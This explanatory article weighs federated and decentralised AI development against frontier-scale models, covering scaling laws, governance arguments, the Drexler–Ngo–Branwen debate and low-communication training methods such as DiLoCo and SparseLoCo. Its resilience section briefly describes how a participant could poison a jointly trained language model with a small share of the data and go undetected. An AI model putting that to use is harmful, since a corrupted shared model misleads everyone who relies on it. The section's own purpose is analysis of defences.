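# Many smaller AI models or a few very large ones: is federated development a viable alternative?

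## What does it mean to build AI from many smaller systems?

A few companies train today's most capable general AI models, known as frontier models, in very large data centres at great expense. Some researchers, start-ups and public bodies instead want AI to be developed through many smaller or jointly built models that belong to many owners. They call this federated, distributed or decentralized AI, but the names don't correspond neatly to distinct ideas. People confuse two proposals in particular. One spreads the training of a single large model over many places, while the other replaces the large model with many small ones that share the work. Telling them apart takes some knowledge of how developers make a language model.

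### How developers make a language model

A language model is a program that predicts text. Its predictions depend on a very large set of numbers called parameters, or weights, and a model's size usually means its number of parameters. The model takes in and produces text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training, the model predicts the next token in a passage. Training software then compares the prediction with the actual token and adjusts the parameters to make the same mistake slightly less likely. A score called the loss measures how bad the predictions are, so a lower loss is better.

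The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the field by over 100 independent experts, describes the stages of developing and running a model. In pre-training, which comes first and takes the most computing, developers run general text through the model for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then adapts the model for use, through further examples from a chosen field or rewards for good answers. A model trained or adapted for one field in this way is a specialist model. The next stage is inference, which means running the finished model to get answers.

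Developers can also take a shortcut called distillation, training a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some researchers have produced highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples from a leading model. Distillation requires an existing teacher, so it can't advance the frontier by itself. Many small models also start from an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download and run.

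### Why developers build large ones

The case for large models rests on scaling laws. For *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained many models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that the loss falls along a smooth curve as parameters, text or computing grow. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by about 0.95, and using ten times the computing, if it is allocated well, multiplies it by about 0.89. Each gain is small, but the trends held over more than six orders of magnitude, and developers responded by training larger and larger models.

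The same work supplies the standard estimate of what a training run takes:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Compute here means the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. The 6 comes from counting. To process one token, the model needs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many again, so four more. For a model of 10 billion parameters and a training text of 1 trillion tokens, the sum is

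6 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹² = 6 × 10²² FLOP.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* on its AI rules gives 10²³ FLOP of training compute as a rough sign that a model counts as general-purpose. European law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has capabilities on a par with the most advanced models. Reaching 10²⁵ FLOP would take about 170 runs like the one in the example.

The formula needs adjusting for mixtures of experts. These models consist of several sub-networks and a small component, the router, which picks a few of them for each token. Only the parameters used for a given token, called active parameters, go into the formula. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, lists a model called Trinity Large with 400 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active. It estimates that training the model on 17 trillion tokens took 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a thirtieth of what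 the total parameter count would suggest. A mixture of experts is still one model, because its sub-networks normally train together and don't work alone.

Size alone is a poor guide to a model's capability. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained over 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They concluded that developers had been making models too big and training them on too little text, and that parameters and training tokens should grow in equal proportion. To test this, they built Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, using the same compute budget as an earlier model, Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher across a wide range of tests.

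That result encourages people who favour small models, though the equation behind it is less kind to them. Hoffmann and colleagues model the loss as

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of tokens, and the other letters are constants that they fit to their runs. E is a floor, since nobody can predict text perfectly. A/N^α is the penalty for having too few parameters, and B/D^β the penalty for too little text. More text shrinks only the last term. On this account a small model gets better with longer training up to a limit, and past that limit only more parameters help.

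Suppose a group has enough compute for 6 × 10²³ FLOP. It could train ten models like the one in the worked example, or one Chinchilla, which takes 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP by the same formula. Kaplan and colleagues measured much smaller models, so their curve is only a rough guide here, but if it holds at this scale, the single model would end with a loss about a tenth lower than that of each of the ten. The ten would have to make up the difference by specialising.

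All of this concerns pre-training loss, but pre-training is no longer the source of most recent progress. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that since January 2025, gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing at the time of use, for instance to have a model write out intermediate steps before it answers. This probably makes parameter counts a worse proxy for capability than they were in 2022. It is much less clear whether it favours small developers, because large companies can apply the same methods to larger models.

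### Four things people call federated or distributed AI

The compute formula has no term for where the computers are or who owns them. In principle, many parties can each supply some of the operations, in several quite different ways.

**One model on scattered machines.** Each computer or cluster, called a node, typically trains a copy of the model on its own share of the text, and now and then the nodes combine their changes. The algorithms that let them do this over slow connections are recent. Google DeepMind (2026) used one to train a model of 12 billion parameters across four regions of the United States. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) reports that two start-ups, Prime Intellect and Nous Research, used much looser groups of machines to train models of around 10 billion parameters, with chips on different continents linked by ordinary internet connections.

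Those three researchers would like policymakers to say "distributed" when one organisation coordinates many sites and "decentralised" when a community supplies the computers and nobody is in charge. The distinction is useful, but strict decentralisation was still only a goal when they wrote, because every project kept some central coordination. In the looser, more common sense, decentralised training means training one model on computers in many places, joined by ordinary internet links and often owned by different parties. Some designs are also permissionless, meaning anyone who follows the protocol can join without prior approval.

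Federated learning in the proper sense trains a shared model on data that stays with its owners. A hospital unable or unwilling to hand over patient records, for example, trains a copy of the model on its own premises and sends out only the changes to the weights. A central server averages the changes from all the hospitals and returns an improved model. *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (Luo, Cai and colleagues, 2026) defines the method by the boundary between organisations, which only updates cross. A company that spreads a training run over its own data centres faces no such boundary and can move its text freely between them.

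Federated learning lets participants keep their own data, but *A Perspective on Decentralizing AI* (Singh, Lu and colleagues) argues that its central server still leaves a few entities in charge of who takes part and who gets the result.

Developers can **train specialist models separately and combine them afterwards**, with no synchronisation during training. In a method called branch-train-merge, they train copies of a model on different subjects and then combine them, for example by averaging their weights. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) presents this as an alternative to continuous synchronisation for large-scale development. Independent groups could cooperate this way, but much of the current use is inside single companies. *Effective Distillation to Hybrid xLSTM Architectures* (2026) gives two examples. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained specialists for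 its V3.2 model and then trained one model on their outputs. The Canadian company Cohere merged specialists to make Command A.

In **an ecosystem of separate models**, each model keeps its own weights and the models cooperate at inference. A router sends each request to a suitable model, or an orchestrator splits a task among several models. Singh and colleagues describe a shift from "monolithic" systems to "polylithic" ones made of several coordinated components, and argue that complex tasks will need components that no single organisation has.

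Of the four, only the ecosystem replaces a large model with many small ones. The other three normally produce a single model, which need not be small.

### How many models, and how many owners?

Kryś and colleagues sort training runs by the number of parties and the number of locations. The table below replaces locations with the number of models, because location matters less than ownership in determining who holds power over AI.

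| | One owner | Many owners |
|---|---|---|
| **One model** | GPT-4.5, which OpenAI trained across several data centres; the 12-billion-parameter model of Google DeepMind | INTELLECT-1, which Prime Intellect trained with computers from many contributors; a model that several hospitals train without pooling records |
| **Many models** | The models of different sizes behind ChatGPT; the specialists that DeepSeek and Cohere trained before combining them | Separately owned models that cooperate through routers or orchestrators |

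Distributed training can still produce a very large model under one company's sole control, as it did with GPT-4.5, which OpenAI trained across many sites. Companies split training this way largely because it is hard to get enough electricity in one place. In 2025, Kryś and colleagues estimated that the largest training runs need well above 100 megawatts, about as much as 80,000 households use. They expect multi-site training to help the leading companies keep growing and so strengthen their position.

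A single company could offer many smaller models instead of one big one. ChatGPT, for example, combines several models of different sizes with web access and other software, and OpenAI owns the whole product.

The plural path is the right-hand column. Even there, the owners can be less independent than their number suggests. Ten organisations might each own a specialist model, but all ten models could be built from the same company's open weights or distilled from the same frontier model. If that company stopped publishing, the ten would keep their existing models but lose their source of improvements.

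### What would count as viable

People often mean different things when they call building AI from many smaller systems viable or hopeless. There are at least four tests of viability, and a project can pass one while failing the others.

A federated system's capability should be compared with the frontier at the same date. Matching a two-year-old frontier model isn't enough, because users will compare the system with what they can get today. The comparison should also be between whole systems, since a group of small models with good tools might do better than any of its members. Benchmarks can only partly settle this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns of an "evaluation gap", meaning that results on tests before release don't reliably predict how useful a system is in practice.

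The cost of reaching the same capability with smaller models depends on what one counts. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so a 10-billion-parameter model needs roughly a seventh as much compute per token as a 70-billion one. A system that runs seven such models on every token uses about as much compute as the large model. Training costs also depend on what is included. Under European Commission guidelines (2025), developers who merge models should add up the compute behind all the merged weights, but those who distil a model may leave out the compute used to train the teacher model. That may be sensible for deciding which legal duties apply, but it greatly understates what a distilled model's capability costs society, because it omits the cost of training the teacher.

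A third test is whether the participants can pay for the work and keep paying. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, not counting the far larger sums that companies spend on data centres. Kryś and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the most prominent start-ups in decentralized training had raised about $145 million in total. To last beyond one successful run, a project must also give contributors a reason to return for later models, and Luo and colleagues still list the design of such incentives among the open problems.

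The last test is how a plural path affects the race between leading developers to build more capable models before their rivals do. It might draw money and users away from that race, leave it unchanged, or speed it up by adding competitors and better methods. A plural path could do well on the other three tests and still have any of these effects. Kryś and colleagues point out that large companies can quickly adopt any training method that gives them an advantage, whoever invented it. An advance that lets a hundred universities train a model together may also let a frontier developer link its data centres to train a larger one.

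## Why do people want an alternative to frontier-scale models?

Most advocates of many smaller models object to something about today's large ones, such as who controls them, whose data goes into them or how much energy they use. Others argue that intelligence comes from many cooperating parts, so AI will develop that way even if nobody plans it. These positions need different evidence. Someone who wants models to have many owners can admit that those models would be weaker, while people who expect AI to be made of many parts can still assume that one company will own them all.

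### Control over the models

Singh and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab object that only a few people make the important decisions about AI. OpenAI and Google have both struggled to make decisions that satisfy everyone with a stake in them, and the researchers think it is unreasonable to ask a few people to run AI services for everyone else. They also object to platforms that lock users in and to companies that profit from people's data without their consent.

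*Federated Learning is a Lens towards a Democratized Future*, a position paper for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, adds the economic objection that training takes more and more computing power, which encourages consolidation among the larger organisations. The paper defends federated learning both as a training method and as a pattern for organising AI development in a more cooperative and accountable way.

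Governments face a similar problem. In *Three principles for growing an AI ecosystem*, a commentary for the Brookings Institution, Taylor, Kehler and colleagues (2025) describe two unsatisfying investments. A government can pay for its own chips, models and energy with no clear way to match the American and Chinese giants, or it can fund scattered small "AI for good" projects. Taylor and colleagues suggest an "Airbus for AI", a public–private consortium of national AI labs from middle powers. It would have many owners, but it wouldn't be small, since they expect it to need high-end computing.

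Spreading out data or computers doesn't by itself spread out control. Singh and colleagues criticize federated learning for relying on a central server, but they propose a network of well-resourced "super-nodes" to enforce rules that keep out bad actors. Whoever runs the super-nodes would have considerable power. That might still be better than relying on one company, particularly if the other participants could replace the operators, but this would depend on how the project is governed rather than on its training algorithm.

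### Data that owners can't or won't hand over

Much useful data never reaches model developers. Singh and colleagues point to patient records in hospitals, trial results in research labs and health measurements that individuals keep. One obstacle is confidentiality. Another is that data is easy to copy, so owners won't show it before they are paid, while buyers won't pay before they can check its quality. Singh and colleagues hope that new methods will let buyers value data without seeing it, but they acknowledge that secure computation over many owners' data is still infeasible in practice.

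*Why Distributed LLM Post-Training and Decentralized Alignment Are Now Essential* (Jiang, Liu and Sarkar, 2026) extends this argument to preference data. After pre-training, developers commonly show people two answers to a question, ask which is better, and train the model to make the preferred answer more likely. This is a large part of alignment, which means getting a model to behave as people want. Developers nearly always collect these judgments in one place.

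Jiang and colleagues think this won't last, because the judgments can be as sensitive as the records they are based on. A doctor who rates a model's diagnosis may reveal something about a patient, and a lawyer who rates its reading of a statute may reveal privileged advice. European data protection law also restricts using data for purposes its owner didn't agree to. Jiang and colleagues don't claim that central collection is illegal, since that depends on details such as consent and the removal of identifying information.

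They also ran a small test with a model of about 16 million parameters and 120 pairs of answers from two public datasets, divided unevenly among five simulated organisations. On their measure of training loss, a model that has learned nothing scores about 0.69. Pooling all the data reduced the loss to about 0.42. The best of four distributed methods reached about 0.55 and another reached 0.62, while the other two barely improved on the starting point. One of those two included a remedy that Jiang and colleagues had proposed for this problem.

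Pooling therefore did better, as expected, but the test is far too small to estimate how large its advantage would be with a real model. None of the five simulated organisations trained alone, so the test also leaves out the comparison that matters most to a hospital. If the law rules out pooling, the hospital has to choose between joining a shared effort and training alone.

### Local languages and values

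Collecting data centrally also affects whose judgments shape a model. According to Jiang and colleagues, the preference data behind frontier models overrepresents English-speaking, Western and high-income people. They attribute this to the economics of annotation. A developer needs workers it can recruit, check and pay from one place, so its workers come from a few places. If groups could contribute without giving up their data, a rural hospital in Kenya or a legal clinic in Bangladesh could help shape a shared model.

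Taylor and colleagues go further and propose giving communities their own models, called "LocalMs". These would be small local language models trained on data that a community holds and governs, perhaps through a trust or cooperative. AI agents would manage the data for the community, with a trustee's duty of loyalty to it. Taylor and colleagues imagine thousands or even millions of such communities, with their models working alongside large ones rather than replacing them. They think falling computing costs and better privacy methods now make this feasible, but they offer no measurements.

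These two proposals conflict more than they seem to. If two communities want opposite answers to the same question, their updates push a joint model's weights in opposite directions, and averaging the updates can produce a model that suits neither. Jiang and colleagues accept this and suggest giving each group its own adapter, a small set of extra weights on top of the shared ones. They add that central training usually settles such conflicts in favour of the majority. Both points are fair, but adapters partly abandon the single shared model, and a frontier company could offer them too.

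### Energy

Varoquaux, Luccioni and Whittaker criticise the pursuit of scale in *Hype, Sustainability, and the Price of the Bigger-is-Better Paradigm in AI* (2024). According to the summary in *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026), they argue that scale doesn't fully explain why AI has improved and that many valuable applications don't need it. They also argue that continued scaling has disproportionate economic costs and environmental harms, distorts research priorities and concentrates decisions in a small group. The framework draws practical advice from this, such as comparing every large model with simpler ones and publishing the energy each uses.

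Complaints about the growing size of AI models predate today's chatbots. *Green AI* (2019) observed that models were growing much faster than their performance was improving, and asked researchers to value efficiency as well as accuracy. It also acknowledged that extra resources still improved performance, though with diminishing returns. The scaling curves that Kaplan and colleagues published a year later show the same pattern, but companies took them as a reason to spend more.

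Energy is a better argument for small models than for joint training. Spreading a training run over a thousand computers doesn't reduce the number of operations. *(Im)possibility of Collective Intelligence* (2022) cites a 2020 study that found federated learning could produce lower carbon emissions than ordinary training, but that result may not apply to language models. Small models may not reduce total energy use either. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) cites the rebound effect, in which greater efficiency lowers the price and people use more. If a small model needs a tenth of the energy per request and people make twenty times as many requests, total energy use doubles.

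### Resilience

Singh and colleagues expect that one compromised component will be less likely to cause a catastrophe if responsibility is divided among many parties. Jiang and colleagues apply the same reasoning to poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in the training data. Poisoning one central dataset can corrupt every product built on it, whereas a dishonest participant in a distributed project controls only its own contribution.

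A single participant may be able to corrupt a shared model. Jiang and colleagues cite earlier work in which poisoning 0.5% of the fine-tuning data significantly changed a model's behaviour, and in a project with 200 equal participants, each one holds that share. The usual defence is to discard updates that differ from the rest, but an honest group with unusual values also produces unusual updates. Jiang and colleagues give the example of a community that distrusts medical institutions, whose updates may look just like those of an attacker spreading misinformation. They know of no method that can tell the two apart.

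Joint training also produces a single model, so a flaw in it reaches everyone who uses it. The resilience argument is stronger for separate models, provided that they aren't all built from the same open weights.

### General ability from many services

None of these arguments depends on small models being as capable as large ones. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) gives a reason to think that a collection of limited systems could be as capable as a large model. Drexler wrote it at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute to challenge the common picture of artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a single agent that improves itself and pursues its own goals.

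His alternative, Comprehensive AI Services, describes AI systems by the services they perform, where a service is a bounded task done with bounded resources. A translation system, for example, turns one text into another. It may need to know a great deal about history or chemistry to translate well, but that knowledge doesn't give it a reason to do anything else.

If AI can gradually automate all human tasks, it can also automate AI research, since people do that now. The collection of services then includes one that develops new services. No single system has to be able to do everything, because the collection can produce a system for whatever someone requests. Drexler considers this ability to develop new services to be general intelligence, and he concludes that AGI agents "offer no compelling value". Services could do the same work, and developers could test the components separately,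 compare rival versions and use some systems to check others.

This conclusion is partly true by definition. Drexler uses "comprehensive" to mean what others mean by "general", so an agent can't offer a service that the full collection lacks. We don't yet know whether people can build the full collection, or whether it would work as well as a single system that cost the same.

Drexler also gives only limited support to the plural path. One company could own all the services. He even sees decisive advantages in centralised development, because a developer that gathers experience from every self-driving car can learn from millions of miles of driving a day. He also thinks that someone will probably build AGI agents unless others prevent it, and that advanced services will make those agents easier to build.

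### One general learner against assembled parts

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Ngo (2019) argues that it is hard to make powerful services safe one by one, or to combine weak ones into something that can compete with a unified agent.

Many tasks don't divide cleanly. For example, while writing his response to Drexler, Ngo had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, revise that impression as he went, and draw on broad background knowledge. He doesn't see how one service could understand the ideas while another wrote the essay. He objects to modules only when people specify their roles in advance, because systems that learn their own internal divisions had already begun to outperform hand-designed ones.

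People also use the same mental abilities for most of what they do. If legal and medical services both require close reading, planning and reasoning about people's motives, building those abilities once should cost less than building them twice. A system that has them can also pick up a new task quickly, whereas a collection of specialist models would need another specialist.

Even so, Ngo agrees with Drexler that services will probably replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before anyone builds a single superhuman AGI. The language models built since then partly support both views. One model now translates, summarises and writes code, which looks more like Ngo's general learner than Drexler's set of specialists. Yet ChatGPT combines several models, and DeepSeek trained specialists while developing its V3.2 model. Developers seem to want a broad shared base first and specialisation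 afterwards, which helps small groups only if they can get access to the base.

### Why tools might turn into agents

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen disputes a different part of the services picture, the hope that systems will stay within narrow limits. A tool AI gives people information and leaves the action to them, as a map program does when it suggests a route, while an agent AI acts by itself. Branwen argues that agents will beat tools on both cost and intelligence.

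The cost argument rests on Amdahl's law, which limits how much one can gain by speeding up part of a process. If a person accounts for a share *h* of the total time, then even an infinitely fast AI can speed up the whole by at most

1/*h*.

When *h* is one half, the limit is a factor of two. Suppose a job takes nine hours of AI work and one hour of human review. If better AI cuts the nine hours to one, review grows from a tenth of the total time to half, and dropping it becomes more tempting. Branwen's example is chess played by teams of people and programs. At first people chose most of the moves, but from around 2007 teams increasingly won by exploiting human mistakes.

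The intelligence argument is that acting helps a system learn. An agent can choose which examples to study, which experiments to run and how long to think. It can also decline to act and simply serve as a tool, so in principle it should never do worse than one. This assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting is useless, which can be a hard condition to meet.

Drexler replies that competition pushes people to hand over some decisions to AI much more than others. In trading or combat, speed matters so much that they may accept the risk. Strategic decisions have higher stakes and allow more time, so people can take advice from AI and still decide for themselves. Branwen accepts that regulation and fear of disasters may slow the move to agents, but expects the pressure to persist. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a web page that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*,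 says that current developers are trying to build agents because their users want them.

Branwen is probably right about the commercial pressure, but it doesn't directly favour large models, because several small models under an orchestrator can also act as an agent. The orchestrator, however, has to choose the services, combine them and follow a long plan, and Ngo expects that job to require broad knowledge of the world. If he is right, small specialists would still need a large generalist model to coordinate them.

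### The next jump in intelligence as a social one

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, who all have ties to a Google research team, argue instead in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026) that general intelligence was never the property of a single mind.

They argue that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new forms of cooperation. Primate intelligence grew with the size of social groups, language let knowledge build up over generations, and writing and bureaucracy let institutions do what no single member could. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts didn't understand their effect on the whole economy, but the system worked anyway. They expect the next leap to come from billions of people working with even larger numbers of AI agents that copy themselves, divide up problems and recombine the results.

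They also cite an experiment on two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. These steps often resemble a debate between different perspectives, with questions and corrections. By their account, prompting and amplifying this conversational style showed that it contributes to the models' accuracy. In related work, models became more conversational even though their training rewarded only correct answers.

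The experiment plausibly supports the idea that debate helps reasoning, but it is weak evidence for developing many separate models, because each debate takes place inside one model. If a model can critique its own reasoning, its owner has less need for other developers' models to do so. The vision of countless agents is also weak support, since the agents could all be copies of one company's model.

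The historical analogy is also limited. People formed groups partly because they couldn't enlarge their brains or copy knowledge directly from one person to another, whereas developers can do both with models. Cooperation may still turn out to be the better way to add capability, but we can't infer that from human history, because people never had those alternatives.

### What the dispute about intelligence comes down to

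These disagreements reflect different ideas of what intelligence is. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) calls them realism and pluralism. Realists think intelligence is one universal capacity that science can discover, and that we can rank systems by how much of it they have. Pluralists think there are many capacities, each tied to a setting, and no common scale for comparing them. For example, a desert ant finds its way home by tracking distance and direction, which works well on a featureless plain and badly in a forest. A pluralist sees little sense in asking whether the ant navigates more intelligently than a forest animal.

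A formula from Legg and Hutter, which Oldenburg and colleagues use to illustrate realism, makes the difference concrete. It defines the intelligence of a system π as

Υ(π) = Σ w<sub>μ</sub> V<sub>μ</sub>(π)

where V<sub>μ</sub>(π) is how well the system does in environment μ, and w<sub>μ</sub> is the weight that the environment gets. Suppose that system A scores 0.9 in medicine and 0.3 in law, while system B scores 0.5 and 0.6. With equal weights, A wins by 0.60 to 0.55. If law gets a weight of 0.7 and medicine 0.3, B wins by 0.57 to 0.48. A realist believes that some weighting is correct. A pluralist regards any choice of weights as a decision about what matters to someone.

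Realists and pluralists also interpret scaling laws differently. Realists see steady improvement across many tasks as progress towards general intelligence, while pluralists see developers getting better at their own benchmarks. So realists tend to favour unified models and pluralists specialised ones, though Oldenburg and colleagues stress that many researchers fall in between.

But pluralism doesn't show that many small models will win. A large model could have many separate skills, and a group of small models could work together well enough to impress a realist. The practical way to choose a system is to compare the options task by task, which both sides can accept.

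### Claims about what is good and claims about what will work

Drexler called his model "mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive" in his workshop slides, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019). Other arguments for developing many smaller models also mix description with prescription, and few of their proponents say how much of each their argument contains. The table separates the two kinds of claim and adds evidence that could test the descriptive ones.

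| Argument | What would be good | What has to work | Evidence that could test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | More people have a say over AI | Joint projects give members real influence | Records of who decides on data, releases and access, and whether members can leave with a usable model |
| Closed data | Owners contribute without giving up their records | The data adds abilities that other models lack | The same tests for the joint model, each owner's own model and a current frontier model |
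| Local values | Models serve communities outside the rich West | Local training beats a frontier model with good instructions | Blind ratings by local speakers |
| Energy | AI uses less energy | Savings per task exceed the growth in use | Metered energy per completed task, and the number of tasks over time |
| Resilience | One failure doesn't spread everywhere | Separate models fail independently | The same attack on many models, with a count of how many fail together |
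| Services and social intelligence | People keep control over bounded systems | Groups of limited models match one general model | Long, hard-to-divide tasks at equal total cost |

Evidence can also inform the value judgments, though less directly. Researchers can ask a hospital or a community how much capability it would give up for control over its model, and can observe whether it keeps that model when a better frontier model comes out. Taylor and colleagues want local models to work alongside large ones, so their case can hold even if people would give up only a little capability. The case for replacing large models with small ones also requires the claim in the table's last row to be true.

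## How can scattered computers train one model together?

Several owners can pool their computers to train one model only if the computers don't spend most of their time waiting for each other's results. Home internet links are often a thousand times slower than the links inside a data centre, so a method that works well in a data centre can be useless over home connections. Most of the research therefore looks for ways to exchange results less often or send less data each time.

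### Why ordinary training needs data-centre links

To adjust the parameters, training software computes the gradient, a list with one number for each parameter that shows how the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly. Each adjustment, called a step, uses a fresh batch of text.

The simplest way to train one model on several machines is data parallelism. Every machine holds a full copy of the model and computes a gradient on its own share of the batch. The machines then average their gradients and make the same adjustment, which keeps the copies identical. But a gradient contains one number for every parameter in the model, and the machines have to exchange gradients at every step.

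Suppose that a model has 10 billion parameters, that each step takes 23 seconds, and that a node can upload 60 megabits per second (Mbps). The step time is roughly that of INTELLECT-1, and the upload speed is typical for a home according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). At 32 bits per number, uploading one gradient takes

(10 × 10⁹ × 32 bits) / (60 × 10⁶ bits per second) ≈ 5,300 seconds,

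or 89 minutes. The node would compute for 23 seconds and then upload for an hour and a half, so communication would take up 99.6% of its time. Epoch AI did a similar sum for DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, counting traffic in both directions. Training it this way would take about 5,000 years.

Data centres avoid this with special wiring. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) gives speeds of hundreds of gigabytes per second for links inside a server and tens of gigabytes per second for links between servers. At 40 gigabytes per second, the 89-minute exchange takes one second. Messages also arrive within microseconds, whereas a round trip over the internet takes tens or hundreds of milliseconds.

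Ordinary training also needs every machine to finish every step. A slow machine delays all the others, and a broken one stops the run. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, and had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. A company can keep spare machines and restart from a saved copy of the model. That doesn't work if the machines belong to volunteers and one leaves every few minutes.

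### Exchanging results less often

Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced the best-known remedy, DiLoCo (for "distributed low-communication" training), in 2023. Each node trains alone for many steps, then shares the total change in its weights.

Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, set out the original method before they extend it. All M nodes start from the same weights θ. Node m takes H steps on its own share of the text, called inner steps, and ends with weights θ<sub>m</sub>. It then computes its pseudo-gradient,

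Δ<sub>m</sub> = θ − θ<sub>m</sub>

and the nodes average their pseudo-gradients:

Δ = (Δ<sub>1</sub> + Δ<sub>2</sub> + … + Δ<sub>M</sub>) / M

An outer step then turns this average into new shared weights. It treats Δ as if it were an ordinary gradient and applies momentum, which means that it also takes account of the direction of earlier outer steps. In a common form of the rule that DiLoCo uses, known as Nesterov momentum,

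v<sub>new</sub> = μv + Δ

θ<sub>new</sub> = θ − η(Δ + μv<sub>new</sub>)

where v is the running record of past changes, μ sets how much of that record to keep, and η sets the size of the step.

If a weight starts at 1.00 and two nodes move it to 0.90 and 0.94, their pseudo-gradients are 0.10 and 0.06, which average 0.08. With μ = 0 and η = 1, the outer step gives 0.92, the average of the two nodes' weights. Momentum moves the weight further if earlier rounds moved it the same way, and can hold it back if they moved it the other way. The DiLoCo paper found that using momentum produced much better models than plain averaging.

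In the example, if H is 100, the node trains for 38 minutes between exchanges. It then sits idle during an 89-minute upload, which takes up 70% of its time, down from 99.6%.

A larger H would help further, and Epoch AI reports that DiLoCo's inventors went up to 500 inner steps with only a small loss of quality. But the copies drift apart while they train alone, which limits how long they can go without an exchange. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) used 30 inner steps in *Covenant-72B* and say that exchanging only every 100 steps makes the result worse.

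### Sending smaller updates, and sending them in the background

Nodes can also send each number less precisely, which is called quantization. With 8 bits per number instead of 32, the upload in the example takes 22 minutes, and communication falls to 37% of the node's time. Prime Intellect used this combination of 100 inner steps and 8-bit values to train INTELLECT-1, which also had 10 billion parameters. Its exchanges took about 8 minutes on average, so its nodes must have had faster connections than the one in the example.

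Douillard, Rush and colleagues tested how far quantization can go, using a model of 2 billion parameters and simulating frequent hardware failures. Going from 16 bits to 4 raised the loss by only 0.09%. At 2 bits the loss rose by 32%, and at 1 bit by 83%, which would ruin the model.

Nodes can also keep training while they upload. Streaming DiLoCo, which Google researchers published in 2025, divides the weights into fragments and sends them at different times. Nodes still send each fragment only once every H steps, but the traffic is spread evenly instead of coming in one burst. They continue their inner steps while a fragment travels and apply the combined result a few steps late. In the paper's experiments, short delays made little difference to quality.

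With 20 fragments, the node in the example would send 500 million numbers every five steps. At 8 bits per number, the upload takes 67 seconds, less than the 115 seconds needed to compute five steps, so the node can keep computing while it sends. At 32 bits, the upload would take 267 seconds, so the link would be too slow even with streaming.

SparseLoCo, the method behind Covenant-72B, sends far less. Most of the numbers in a pseudo-gradient are small, so each node sends only the largest and saves the rest for later. In the notation of Lidin and colleagues, slightly simplified, node r sends

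sent<sub>r</sub> = Q(Top-k(βe<sub>r</sub> + Δ<sub>r</sub>))

and keeps

e<sub>r,new</sub> = βe<sub>r</sub> + Δ<sub>r</sub> − sent<sub>r</sub>

Top-k picks the k largest values, Q quantizes them, and e<sub>r</sub>, called error feedback, stores what the node has not yet sent. The factor β, which was 0.95 in the Covenant run, makes older values in this store fade slowly.

Suppose that a weight changes by 0.3 in every round and that only values above 0.8 are in the top k. The node sends nothing for that weight in the first round. In the second, the total is 0.95 × 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.585, which is still too small. In the third it reaches 0.856, and the node sends it. Small but steady changes are therefore sent, but later. Lidin and colleagues describe this as compression without information loss, which is a little too strong, because a β below 1 discards part of the store each round.

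The compression ratio follows from how SparseLoCo divides up the weights. It cuts them into chunks of 4,096 and sends 64 values from each. Every value needs 2 bits for its size and 12 bits for its position in the chunk, since 2¹² = 4,096. A chunk therefore takes

64 × (12 + 2) = 896 bits

whereas sending all of it at full precision takes

4,096 × 32 = 131,072 bits.

The second number is about 146 times the first. Most of the bits encode positions. In theory, 7.36 bits per position would be enough, which would raise the ratio to about 219, but Lidin and colleagues found that encoding positions so tightly took too much extra work.

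Error feedback is probably why SparseLoCo works with 2-bit values when 2 bits did so much damage in Google's test. A node that rounds a number badly can store the error and correct it in a later round. Google's test compressed every value and apparently didn't store the errors, so the two results don't contradict each other.

The table shows how each change affects the node in the example. It counts only uploads and assumes that the node stops training during them.

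| Method | Training between exchanges | Upload time | Share of time spent communicating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange at every step, 32-bit | 23 seconds | 89 minutes | 99.6% |
| H = 100, 32-bit | 38 minutes | 89 minutes | 70% |
| H = 100, 8-bit | 38 minutes | 22 minutes | 37% |
| H = 100, 146-fold compression | 38 minutes | 36 seconds | 1.6% |
| H = 30, 146-fold compression | 11.5 minutes | 36 seconds | 5% |
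| Exchange at every step, 146-fold compression | 23 seconds | 36 seconds | 61% |

Compression alone isn't enough, as the last row shows. The node also needs to exchange results less often. With both changes, a home connection is fast enough in theory.

In the Covenant run, however, the amount each node had to download grew with the number of participants, because each node uploaded its update to online storage and then fetched all the other nodes' updates. With 20 nodes, the one in the example would have to fetch about 5 gigabytes per round, which takes a manageable 83 seconds at 500 Mbps. With 1,000 nodes, it would take more than an hour.

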